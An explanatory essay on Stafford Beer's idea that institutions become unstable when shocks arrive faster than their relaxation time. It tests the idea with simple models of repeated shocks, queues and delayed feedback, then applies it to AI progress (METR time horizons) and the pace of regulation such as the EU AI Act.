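# Stafford Beer's relaxation time and whether AI change outpaces institutions

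## What did Stafford Beer mean by relaxation time?

Stafford Beer (1926–2002) was a British management scientist who applied cybernetics, the study of control in animals, machines and societies, to running organisations. Liverpool John Moores University, which holds his library and papers, calls him the founder of management cybernetics. In a 1973 Canadian radio lecture, he argued that an institution becomes unstable when shocks reach it faster than it can settle after each one. He called the settling time its relaxation time. He meant institutions of every kind, from firms to governments. One can also compare the time between changes in artificial intelligence with the time that the institutions meant to govern it need to settle, though Beer did not do so himself.

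Beer came to the subject through industry. According to *The Cybernetic Brain*, Andrew Pickering's history of the British cyberneticians, he studied philosophy and psychology for a year at University College London, served in the army in India, and joined a steel company in Sheffield in 1949. There he set up a group for operational research, the scientific study of how to run complicated operations. He read Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1950. He later led more than seventy scientists at United Steel, founded a consultancy in 1961 and worked independently from 1970. In his first book, published in 1959, he classed the brain, the economy and the company as "exceedingly complex" systems, which nobody could fully describe or reliably predict. A manager cannot foresee every shock to such a system, so much depends on whether and how quickly the organisation recovers.

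### Perturbation, variety and Ashby's Law

A perturbation is an outside disturbance that moves a system away from its stable state. In *Brain of the Firm*, his 1972 book on the control of organisations, Beer excluded from this definition interference too slight to affect how the system works, such as dropping a matchstick on an elephant, and interference that destroys the system, such as shooting the elephant. Equilibrium is the state the system returns to if nothing else disturbs it for long enough, and the relaxation time is how long the return takes.

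Strictly speaking, many systems never fully settle. In the simplest case, the displacement shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/τ), where τ is the time constant. After 3τ, about 5% of the displacement remains, and it is reasonable to call the system settled.

Beer measured complexity by variety, the number of possible states of a system. A lamp with one switch has a variety of 2. Ten lamps have a variety of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so variety grows much faster than the number of parts.

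He took the idea from the psychiatrist and cybernetician Ross Ashby, along with Ashby's law that only variety can absorb variety. Suppose that twelve different disturbances can strike a system, that its regulator has three possible responses, and that under any one response the twelve disturbances lead to twelve different results. Each result can then occur at most three times, once per response, so even the best regulator leaves at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different results. Holding the system to a single result takes twelve responses, and a regulator with only three cannot make up the difference through more effort or better intentions.

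A regulator that has too little variety can use an attenuator or an amplifier. An attenuator cuts the variety it must handle, as when a tax office makes every taxpayer fit one of six categories. An amplifier increases the variety of its responses, as when the office lets its clerks settle unusual cases themselves. People can mistake one for the other. Beer argued in the fourth of his 1973 lectures, partly transcribed in Solving for Pattern's *Stafford Beer*, that education and the communications media, which we take for amplifiers, mostly narrow what we are able to think about.

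### The tennis ball and the cat

In the first of those lectures, the Massey Lectures published as *Designing Freedom*, Beer describes a tennis ball hung on elastic between two poles. When a cat swipes at it, the ball swings less and less until it comes to rest where it began. The swipe is the perturbation, the resting place is the equilibrium, and the time the ball takes to settle is the relaxation time. The ball settles after each swipe only if the cat waits at least that long before the next one. If the cat keeps striking sooner, the ball never stops, and an observer can't find out where it would have come to rest.

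The next example is a web of forty elements, each connected to all the others. Each can pass a movement to the other 39, so there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 channels of communication, counting each direction separately. If each element has only two states, such as moving or still, the web has 2⁴⁰ possible states, just over a trillion. When the cat hits one ball, its neighbours move too, and their movement travels back along the elastic and disturbs the first ball again.

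This is why Beer expected large organisations to settle slowly. A new instruction to one department changes the work of five others, and their adjustments create new problems for the first, which then has to adjust again. Solving for Pattern gives Beer's own summary of the model, which is that higher variety means greater flux. A physical web with plenty of friction can settle quickly however big it is. But Beer's claim was about offices and ministries, where it is plausible because departments can take a long time to agree.

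No one can run an organisation with a million million states by attending to each of them, so institutions cut the variety down. They have three ways of doing it, and some illustrative numbers bring out how drastic each is:

- Group the members. If forty people form five departments that deal with one another only as departments, 20 channels and 32 states remain at that level.
- Close channels. A strict hierarchy in which everyone except the head has one superior leaves 78 of the 1,560.
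- Restrict what members may do. Rules that hold twenty of the forty in a fixed state bring the total down to 2²⁰, about a million.

Beer called the mode of organisation a "variety controller" for this reason. He did not object to it as such, and no large body could work otherwise. But he worried about how much useful information passed through channels that no organisation chart showed. According to *The Cybernetic Brain*, he had collected scores of cases of foremen in neighbouring departments who kept each other informed over tea or by telephone. When a company computerised its departments, it automated the channels on the chart, and the foremen's channel disappeared.

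### The hypothesis of 1973

Beer applied the model to the history of institutions. In his account, their founders built them long ago to handle a certain amount of variety and a certain range of perturbations, arriving at a certain average frequency, and society found their relaxation time acceptable. Then populations grew, more states became possible, and the institutions added more and more restrictions until they were, in Solving for Pattern's transcription, "nearly solid with organizational restrictions". Meanwhile the perturbations became more varied and more frequent.

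Beer hypothesised that the average relaxation time of our institutions is now longer than the average interval between perturbations, and that the institutions are therefore permanently unstable. If T is the interval and 3τ is the settling time, the condition is 3τ > T. Growth and accumulated restrictions push an institution towards this condition by lengthening its settling time, while faster change outside the institution does so separately by shortening the interval.

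Beer called an institution "unstable" if it never gets back to rest. This is a weaker condition than instability in mathematics, where the disturbance grows. He gave no figure for either average. Thomas and van Zwanenberg (2005), in *Stafford Beer in memoriam*, quote him dismissing his reputation as a prophet as "nonsense" and saying that he studied the systems in which firms are embedded. So his hypothesis is best read as a diagnosis that someone would still have to confirm by measurement.

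Beer argued that if an institution never settles, the people inside it have no stable state to recognise. They therefore cannot learn, because they have nothing to compare the results of their actions with, and by the time a result appears, the next shock has blurred it. If they cannot learn, the institution cannot adapt. Its policy changes are guesses, and it finally collapses. Beer compared the collapse to a breaking wave, which holds its shape as it travels and then loses it all at once.

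The step from never settling to never learning is doubtful. A sailor learns to steer in water that is never still, because over many trials the effect of the rudder can be distinguished from the motion of the waves. This requires repetition and waves of roughly the same kind. Beer's argument is therefore strongest for institutions facing shocks that are both frequent and new, and he does say in his history that the range of perturbations has grown along with their frequency.

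It also explains why he thought the natural reaction makes matters worse. An institution in trouble enforces the old rules harder, adds approvals and narrows discretion. This works in a stable world, where the rules prescribe the right responses to familiar disturbances. But each such rule removes possible responses, and by Ashby's Law an institution that meets more kinds of disturbance needs more responses. Tightening therefore widens the gap between the responses the institution has and those it needs. It may also lengthen the settling time, since a case that a clerk could have closed in an afternoon now waits for a committee. The people in charge see disorder increase and conclude that they have not been strict enough.

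### The earlier version in *Brain of the Firm*

Beer makes a similar comparison in *Brain of the Firm*. In the summary that opens the book's first part, he suggests that the lags in our systems of implementation could be longer than the average interval between new technological impacts, and adds that if so "there is bound to be trouble". He does not use the term relaxation time in that sentence, and an implementation lag is slightly different. It is the time it takes to put a response in place, whereas a relaxation time runs until the whole system has settled, which may be years after the new computer or department is up and running. The sentence also covers only technological perturbations, and Beer offers it as a conjecture ("it could be"), whereas he makes a contention in the 1973 lecture.

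In Chapter 1, Beer argues that people have to adapt to the rate of change rather than to the changes themselves. He grants that no single invention is cause for alarm. The crossbow must have looked like the end of civilised war, but people soon found a defence against each new weapon. For most of two thousand years, the fastest way to travel was on a galloping horse, and people left the world much as they had found it. Then steam, the internal combustion engine, the turbine and the rocket came in quick succession. Computers in 1970 were a million times faster than those of the late 1940s. As a warning, he cites the dinosaurs, which he says were overtaken by the rate of change rather than by any special event, though geologists now blame an asteroid.

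Beer did not think such curves climb for ever. He reported that one mathematical model consistent with the known data has the world's population becoming infinite by 2026, but he did not believe the result, writing that nature "does not lightly run to infinities". An exponential curve stays finite at every date, but a hyperbolic curve, which grows as 1/(t₀ − t), becomes infinite at t₀. Growth in nature usually follows an S-shape, starting slowly, then speeding up, then flattening as it nears a limit. The overall curve of technical progress is the envelope of many S-curves, one for each technology, so it will probably flatten too, unless it is itself only one piece of a larger curve.

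If the curve flattens, the interval between technological impacts stops shrinking, and institutions get time to catch up. But it is hard to know when this will happen. Beer gives the example of a board of directors that draws a straight line through a few years of figures. The figures look the same at both bends of the S, but a line drawn from the lower bend badly underestimates future growth, while one drawn from the upper bend predicts growth that will never happen.

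In the second edition, of 1981, Beer mostly added to the old text rather than rewriting it, and the additions are gloomier. He faults himself for having mentioned only technological change when social and political change also mattered, which brings the argument closer to the broad perturbations of the 1973 lecture. The new management he had foreseen had foundered. *The Cybernetic Brain* quotes a guess from the same edition that organisations can face no more than a quarter of the reshaping they need for long-term survival, which is why so many of them are continuously reorganising. They resemble a ball that never stops swinging, although part of the disturbance comes from their own unfinished reorganisations.

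### *Platform for Change* and the health service

*Platform for Change* (1975) collects fifteen statements and lectures that Beer wrote for particular audiences. One of them, "The Liberty Machine", is his keynote address on cybernetics and the environment, given in Washington in October 1970, according to Grogan (2022), in *Stafford Beer Bibliography to January 1994*. The book's general complaint, as Li summarises it in *Reader's Guide to Platform for Change*, is that society is now in continuous change, while its institutions were built to adapt to a different set of problems. Beer called such institutions "esoteric boxes", bodies with their own rules that have survived partly by adapting as little as they could. Li's list of ten key concepts includes requisite variety but not relaxation time. The Massey Lecture is the best source to quote for the explicit comparison between average relaxation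 time and average interval.

Another lecture in the collection, which Beer gave to administrators of Britain's National Health Service in 1970, illustrates the argument with a real institution. He told them that they ran three monolithic blocks, preoccupied with internal power struggles, and that the service should organise itself around an electronic record for each patient. Thomas and van Zwanenberg trace the reforms that followed. An inquiry in 1983 led to a scheme for management budgeting. A Resource Management Initiative, which cost £445 million, began in 1986 to classify patients by the cost of treating them. Difficulties in delivering that system led to another programme. In the 1990s the government introduced an internal market, whose contracts depended on the cost data that the earlier schemes had failed to produce. An official strategy called the case for electronic records compelling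 only in 1998, twenty-eight years after Beer had made it.

Thomas and van Zwanenberg blame a lack of operational research and the treatment of information as a commodity. The sequence also fits Beer's 1973 hypothesis, since each reform began before the last had settled and nobody could tell which of them had worked. The fit is imperfect, because the shocks came from the government that owned the service, which could have spaced them out. The health service also kept treating patients and did not collapse, although it wasted millions.

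## Do frequent disturbances make a system unstable?

The health service never settled between reforms, yet it went on treating patients. It was unstable in Beer's sense, but not in the usual scientific sense, in which an unstable system keeps moving away from equilibrium after a slight disturbance. SERC's *Equilibrium, Stability, and Behavior over time* (2006) gives the example of a ball balanced on an upturned bowl. Beer's tennis ball is stable in the scientific sense because it doesn't fly off, even when the cat strikes it too often for it to come to rest.

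The difference matters because an institution can go decades without settling and still do its job, whereas one that drifts ever further from where it should be must eventually fail. Beer expected the first kind to collapse too. Three small models, none of them Beer's, help show when failing to settle leads to collapse.

### Shocks of a fixed size

Suppose that each shock pushes an institution J units away from equilibrium, that a shock arrives every T months, and that the displacement decays with time constant τ. Each new shock adds to whatever remains of the old ones. After enough repetitions, the displacement reaches the same peak P every time. It then decays to P·e^(−T/τ), and the next shock brings it back to P. So P = P·e^(−T/τ) + J, which gives

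P = J/(1 − e^(−T/τ)).

Disturbances add an average of J/T to the institution's displacement per month, and the institution corrects 1/τ of its displacement per month. In the long run the two must balance, so the average displacement is Jτ/T.

The University of Illinois' *First-Order Step Response* gives the rule that a system settles in three time constants. If the institution's time constant τ is 12 months, it needs 36 months to settle.

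| Months between shocks | Just before a shock | Average | Just after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.05J | 0.33J | 1.05J |
| 24 | 0.16J | 0.50J | 1.16J |
| 12 | 0.58J | 1.00J | 1.58J |
| 6 | 1.54J | 2.00J | 2.54J |
| 3 | 3.52J | 4.00J | 4.52J |

With a shock every 24 months, the institution fails Beer's test, but its peak is only 16% higher than that of a single isolated shock. With a shock every three months, the peak is 4.5J, which is much worse but still bounded. The peak doesn't jump when the interval between shocks drops below 36 months. The course notes *First-order systems* put a system at 95% of its final value after 3τ and 98% after 4τ, and an engineer may use either as the settling time. With shocks every 40 months, the institution would pass the test if the settling time is 3τ and fail if it is 4τ.

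Real institutions do have breaking points. If this one breaks at 3J, it fails when the interval between shocks, T, is below about 0.41τ, or 4.9 months. Beer's threshold of 36 months is more than seven times as long. Starting from rest, with a shock every three months, the institution survives four shocks and breaks at the fifth, a year after the first. If the shocks were twice as large, the critical interval would be about 13 months, and if they were half as large, it would be about 2 months. The frequency of the shocks alone therefore doesn't determine whether the institution survives.

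Simple decay also leaves out the possibility that a badly damaged system recovers more slowly, or not at all. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2018) includes this possibility in a model of a fishery. Left alone, the stock grows to 100 kilotonnes if it is above 20 and dies out if it is below 20. If the fleet takes 12 kilotonnes every three months, the stock ends up oscillating between roughly 73 and 85. If the fleet takes 40 kilotonnes every ten months, the stock collapses, even though the annual catch is the same 48 kilotonnes and the stock has longer to recover between catches.

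The same fishery example partly supports Beer's worry. An undisturbed stock at its full size can lose almost 80 kilotonnes and recover. Under the harvest of 12 kilotonnes every three months, one extra loss of 35 kilotonnes pushes the stock below 54 kilotonnes, and it then dies out if the fishing continues. The stock looks healthy, but the regular harvests have cut the extra loss it can survive by more than half. An institution that copes with a steady run of small crises may likewise look healthy but be less able to survive a large one.

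More time between shocks doesn't always help, either. Meyer and colleagues applied identical pulses of meltwater to a model of Atlantic Ocean circulation with two variables, temperature and salinity. The circulation stayed in its present regime when the pulses were 0.1 time units apart, but switched to the opposite one when they were 1 unit apart. After a pulse, the system moves away from equilibrium before returning to it, and the longer gap gave it time to move away before the next pulse hit. A half-finished reorganisation could leave an institution exposed in a similar way, with the old procedures gone and the new ones not yet working.

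### Shocks that multiply the disorder

So far each shock has added a fixed amount of disorder, but some shocks change the rules by which the institution recovers. Beer's emphasis on frequency is much closer to the truth for these shocks. Control theorists study such cases as switched systems, which jump from one set of dynamics to another. According to *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021), a switched system can be unstable even if every subsystem is stable, but it is stable if it spends long enough in each subsystem after a switch. The minimum time between switches is called the dwell time.

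A reorganisation can multiply whatever disorder is already present by a factor μ, because staff must redo all the unfinished business of the last reorganisation under the new rules. If the disorder then decays as before, it changes by a factor of μ·e^(−T/τ) over a full cycle, so it grows without limit if T is less than τ ln μ. If each reorganisation doubles the disorder and τ is 12 months, the critical interval is 8.3 months. At shorter intervals, even a small amount of disorder eventually becomes large. This threshold would match Beer's 3τ only if each reorganisation multiplied the disorder about twentyfold.

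Beer also compared averages, which can hide a dangerous burst of shocks. In *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) distinguish systems in which every interval between switches must meet a minimum length from those in which only the average must, with a limited number of rapid switches allowed. They give a counterexample in which a minimum guarantees stability if every interval meets it, but not if only the average does. In the example with fixed-size shocks, one shock a year gives a peak of 1.58J, below the breaking point of 3J. Four shocks in one month, followed by nearly four quiet years, have the same average frequency but break the institution.

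### Limited capacity

Under simple decay, an institution twice as far from equilibrium corrects itself twice as fast. This assumption is optimistic, since an office with limited staff can't work faster indefinitely as the files pile up. Similarly, in a department store, another of Beer's examples, the queue grows if customers arrive faster than the assistants can serve them.

Suppose one official needs six weeks per case and a new case arrives every four weeks. Thirteen cases arrive in a year and the official completes about 8.7, so the backlog grows by about 4.3 cases a year. This is real drift, and Beer's criterion identifies it exactly if "relaxation time" means the time needed per case, because the queue grows without limit when that time is longer than the interval between arrivals.

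With a second official, the office can complete 17.3 cases a year, so it keeps up with the thirteen that arrive. The officials are busy about three quarters of the time, and there is no growing backlog. But each case still takes six weeks and a new one still comes every four, so there is always unfinished work, and by Beer's criterion the office is permanently unstable. The criterion is wrong here because it doesn't account for how many shocks an institution can handle at once.

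The displacement grows without limit if J/T, the rate at which disturbance arrives, exceeds the institution's maximum rate of correction. For example, an institution that needs at least six months to correct one shock of size J, but gets one every three months, falls behind by 2J a year.

A defender of Beer could reply that the departments in his web disturb one another, unlike independent officials. This is a good reply. If a fraction p of completed cases each create one further case, the thirteen original cases become 13/(1 − p), and the two officials fall behind once p exceeds a quarter. An institution with plenty of staff for its original cases can therefore fall behind because its own decisions create more work.

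Keeping up on average doesn't guarantee a quick answer, either. If cases arrive at random and vary in difficulty as the simplest queueing models assume, the two-person office takes about 14 weeks on average to complete a case after it arrives, although only six of those weeks are spent working on it. One official who needs 3.6 weeks per case and receives a case every four weeks also keeps up, but under the same assumptions the average case takes 36 weeks. This office would meet Beer's criterion, since 3.6 is less than 4, although its clients would be unlikely to call it stable.

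In 1993, landscape ecologists considering parallel recovery in forests proposed describing a landscape by two ratios. The first is the interval between disturbances divided by the time a disturbed site takes to mature. The second is the size of a disturbance divided by the size of the landscape. They then simulated a landscape on a grid, placing disturbances of a fixed size at random locations and set intervals, with each disturbed site growing back on a fixed course.

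When the interval between disturbances was long compared with the recovery time and each disturbance was small, the landscape was stable and varied little, like the hardwood forests of the north-eastern United States. When the interval was about as long as the recovery time and each disturbance covered a large proportion of the landscape, as in the subalpine forest of Yellowstone, the landscape was still stable but varied a great deal. The ecologists concluded that a landscape might become unstable only when the interval was much shorter than the recovery time and the disturbances were large. It could then turn into something else, as can happen in dry country after the pattern of fires changes.

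Beer's criterion compares only the time between disturbances with the time needed to recover, but the share of the system that each disturbance affects also matters. Suppose five fires occur in the time that one burnt site takes to recover. If each burns 1% of the forest, about 5% of the forest is recovering at any moment, and if each burns half, about 97% is. For institutions, the equivalent question is whether a shock occupies one office or the whole government.

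### A moving equilibrium

The cat disturbs the ball but doesn't move the poles, so the equilibrium stays the same. An institution's equilibrium often changes, for example when an inspectorate has more businesses to inspect every year or a court faces new kinds of dispute. The institution then has to reach a new equilibrium rather than return to the old one.

Suppose the institution closes the gap to its target at a rate of 1/τ per month. *First-order systems* shows that if the target rises steadily, the institution ends up a constant distance behind. If the target rises by J/T per month, that distance is Jτ/T, which equals the average displacement under repeated shocks. An office that suffers regular setbacks can therefore be as far from its target, on average, as one with a steadily rising workload.

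Exponential growth is harder to live with. If the target grows at rate g, the institution ends up growing at the same rate, at some fixed fraction f of the target. Its growth, gf, must equal the rate at which it closes the gap, (1 − f)/τ, and therefore

f = 1/(1 + gτ).

If a target doubles every year (g = 0.693 per year) and an institution has τ = 24 months, the institution's capacity settles at about 42% of what it needs. An inspectorate that should be able to inspect 100 sites can then inspect only 42, a shortfall of 58. A year later it should be able to inspect 200 but can inspect 84, a shortfall of 116. Both its capacity and its shortfall have doubled. Its capacity is always roughly what it needed 15 months earlier.

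Whether this inspectorate is unstable depends on what determines the harm. Its shortfall grows without limit, but the fraction of sites it can inspect doesn't change. The arrangement can last if the harm depends on that fraction, for instance because firms comply when the odds of a visit are 42%, but the position gets worse each year if every uninspected site adds its own risk. Beer's criterion can't be applied in either case, because it uses the interval between shocks and growth this smooth has no separate shocks.

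Shortening τ raises the fraction, but less than proportionally. Halving τ from 24 months to 12 raises it from 42% to 59%. If the target instead begins to double every six months while τ stays at 24 months, the fraction falls to about 27%. If growth keeps accelerating, the fraction keeps falling and never settles.

### Can an institution that never settles learn?

If a system's equilibrium is fixed, people can calculate it without ever seeing the system at rest. In that case, Beer's claim that people can't learn in an institution that never settles is too strong.

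Suppose an observer reads 130 on some scale and, three months later with no shock in between, 123.4. If τ is 12 months, the distance to equilibrium shrinks to 77.9% of its former value in three months, so the equilibrium must be 100. An observer who doesn't know τ can work out both τ and the equilibrium by taking a third reading after another three months without a shock.

The method is sensitive to errors, though. An error of one unit in the second reading shifts the estimate by 4.5 units. An observer who wrongly believes that τ is 24 months gets an equilibrium of about 74 rather than 100. Averaging twenty such estimates typically reduces the effect of reading errors to about one unit. So an institution with good records and a fixed equilibrium can learn while it is being disturbed.

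A moving equilibrium removes much of this advantage. If it moves by one unit every quarter, the average of twenty quarterly estimates shows roughly where it was ten quarters ago. Averaging fewer estimates reduces this lag but leaves more error. If τ is also unknown, the institution's path alone may not show where the equilibrium is. An institution that improves by 2 units a month could have a τ of 12 months and an equilibrium 24 units away, or a τ of 24 months and an equilibrium 48 units away.

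Comparison could solve part of the problem. If a ministry changes a procedure in twenty of its forty offices, chosen at random, shocks that affect all forty alike cancel out when it compares the two groups, so it can learn whether the procedure helped even if no office ever settled. This works less well when the change also affects the other twenty offices, as it would in Beer's web, and it doesn't help with a reform that the whole institution must adopt at once. Beer's argument is strongest for such reforms, where the equilibrium moves and there is no comparison group.

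### Late information

An institution can also be unstable when shocks are rare. Beer pointed out that if government acts on late data, it can end up half a cycle out of step with the economy. Suppose slump and boom alternate over a four-year cycle, and officials decide on extra spending during the slump. If collecting the figures, making the decision and spending the money take two years in total, the money arrives at the height of the boom. A policy designed to halve the swings then makes them 50% larger.

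A delay much shorter than half a cycle can still do harm. A policy that would cancel the swings completely if it came on time makes them larger once the delay exceeds a sixth of the cycle, which is eight months in this example. A weaker policy can be delayed somewhat longer before it makes the swings larger, but it reduces them less when it is on time.

The cycle in that example came from outside, but delay can also produce a cycle when an institution responds to the results of its own earlier responses. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, warn that feedback can cause oscillations and even runaway behaviour. Suppose an institution corrects its displacement at a rate of 1/τ per month, but acts on figures that are d months old. It keeps correcting after the problem has gone, overshoots, and then has to correct in the other direction. These swings die away if d is less than about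 1.57τ, but beyond that they grow, even if there was only one shock.

With τ = 12 months, the limit is a delay of nearly 19 months. If the institution responds twice as strongly to the same figures, τ is 6 months and the limit falls to about 9 months. With figures that are a year old, the slower institution recovers from the shock, while the faster one swings further and further from equilibrium.

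## Is AI changing faster than institutions can adjust?

Lawmakers work with late information too. A bill can take years to pass, and by then the technology it covers may have changed. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. The name caught on with *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a volume that the law professor Gary Marchant edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant argued that the gap exists because many laws are written as if technology stood still, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. In 2019 he and the ethicist Wendell Wallach applied the argument to AI and robotics.

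In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) also credit David Collingridge, who described a related dilemma in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but changing it is expensive by the time the harm is obvious. They add that AI advances exponentially while oversight remains linear. This describes how each progresses, but doesn't provide the two durations needed to apply Beer's criterion.

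### A late law and an unsettled institution

Evidence that a law lags behind technology doesn't by itself support Beer, because an institution can have a pacing problem without the instability he described. A court that applies a rule from 1900 to a new machine may be badly out of date, but it is at rest if it decides its cases predictably. Instability can also occur without a pacing problem, as when a ministry keeps its AI rules current by rewriting them after every new model and so never settles.

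Some legal scholars doubt that law generally lags behind technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses divided the complaint into four problems. A new technology may call for a special law, it may be unclear how existing rules apply to it, those rules may cover too much or too little, or they may have lost their purpose. Many technical changes cause none of these problems. A faster car doesn't require a new law of negligence, and neither does a chatbot that writes better poems. The number of new products is therefore a poor measure of how often the law has to change.

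Meg Leta Jones argues in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018) that law shapes technology as well as reacting to it. Copyright and liability rules, for example, affect which AI products companies think are worth building. Beer's cat is an outside shock, but if Jones is right, institutions have some influence over how often the shocks come.

### Beer's criterion in writing about AI

Few writers seem to apply Beer's ideas to AI by name. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) comes closest. It draws on his viable system model, which sets out the functions an organisation needs to survive, and on his point that a viable organisation must move fast enough for its environment. It suggests that some AI systems may be nearing general intelligence in limited domains while the organisations that build them remain "structurally non-viable". Crooked Timber's *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer* (2023) credits him with seeing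 how badly inherited institutions fit rapid change in communication technology, a broader point that is not about AI.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) reaches a similar idea by a different route. It argues that if an AI system changes faster than the people governing it can understand, challenge and act on what they learn, they may keep their formal authority but lose practical control. This worry is more precise than collapse and easier to check, since one can ask whether a board or regulator has ever stopped anything.

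The nearest thing to a formula is in Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, under the name "control lag":

τ_capability < τ_response

The left side is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems. The right side is the time needed to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. Both are plain durations, so τ here doesn't mean a time constant. The inequality is therefore closer to Beer's account of implementation lag in *Brain of the Firm* than to his 1973 account of relaxation time.

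Sienicki and Sienicki note that existing restrictions may already cover a change, in which case no new response is needed. When one is needed, a company can postpone deployment until it is ready. The size and nature of the changes matter as well as their frequency. The lag becomes worrying when companies repeatedly deploy consequential changes before anyone can assess or constrain them, and whether this is happening has to be judged for particular companies and products.

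### How fast is AI changing?

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days over the whole record, or every 131 days counting only models since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, so the pace appears to have picked up.

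The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

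New models arrive about as often as the time horizon doubles. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 the following February, two and a half to four months apart. The gains from one model to the next were uneven. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the time horizon rose from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6.

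The pace on everyday work is less clear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a similar weakness in METR's own results. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

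However, AI now speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the interval on the left of the inequality could keep shrinking.

### How long do institutions take?

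The European Union's AI Act shows what can happen when a technology changes while lawmakers are still responding to its earlier form.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2022 | Member governments agree their position | 20 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | 26 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | 32 |
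| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | Original date for most remaining rules | 63 |

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, such as screening job applicants. This suits a system with one purpose, but a foundation model has no single intended use, because one company trains it and others adapt it to many purposes. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the member governments agreed a text that left most of the detail on general-purpose AI to a later measure. Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, and the dispute nearly caused the negotiations to fail. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose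 models.

Those duties began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission's power to fine the providers was due to begin a year later. The 32 months is probably the best single estimate of how long the EU took to respond to one identifiable AI shock, and the EU had the advantage of a bill already under negotiation.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready. The rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and by August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The last of them could then take effect more than seven years after the original proposal.

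American agencies are not obviously faster. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that sixteen rules from four agencies had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. In 2012 it found that the workplace safety agency's standards had taken more than seven years on average, ranging from fifteen months to nineteen years. Neither report was about AI, and the sixteen rules were case studies, not a random sample. But the wide ranges show that the time an agency took on one rule is a poor guide to how long the next will take.

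### Why can't one number be divided by the other?

A rule that takes four years spans about 13 doublings if AI doubles every 3.6 months. This doesn't show that AI moves thirteen times as fast as the law, because the choice of doubling is arbitrary. Steady growth at that rate is also tenfold every 12 months and 10% every 15 days, so the same four years span 4 tenfold increases or nearly 100 increases of 10%.

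In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Counting releases avoids the arbitrary multiple, but the size of the shock from each release is unknown. ChatGPT forced the EU to rewrite a bill, while most model updates require no response from regulators. The final AI Act has no separate category for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, but its duties for general-purpose models still apply to the models inside them. This illustrates Sienicki and Sienicki's caveat that existing rules cover part of the change. They also point out that AI capability and institutional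 control have no common scale, and that converting each to a score between 0 and 1 wouldn't give them one.

The institutional figures can both overstate and understate how long adjustment takes. Some of the time in the table is deliberate, since the Act gave companies years to prepare. Agencies can also work on several rules at once, as in the example of the queue with two officials. But adjustment continues after a law takes effect. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies learn and reorganise in response to regulation, often moving a risk elsewhere instead of removing it, and that the largest effects may appear long after implementation.

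A simulation in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests how much this adaptation matters. When the simulated agents learned from experience, 90% of runs remained stable if the authority responded two steps late, but the population went into runaway when the delay reached three. Agents with fixed behaviour stayed stable however sharply the authority responded. So a delay that is harmless when companies are passive could be dangerous when they adapt. It is unknown how many months a step corresponds to.

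Fast recovery doesn't prove that an institution is healthy, either, because it could meet Beer's criterion by returning quickly to a bad equilibrium. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) simulated shocks to a society of people and AI systems. With moderate governance, the society recovered in 4.0 to 7.4 time units. With no governance, it also recovered quickly, but to a state with much more conflict. With too much governance, a shock to the governance system itself took 85 time units to pass.

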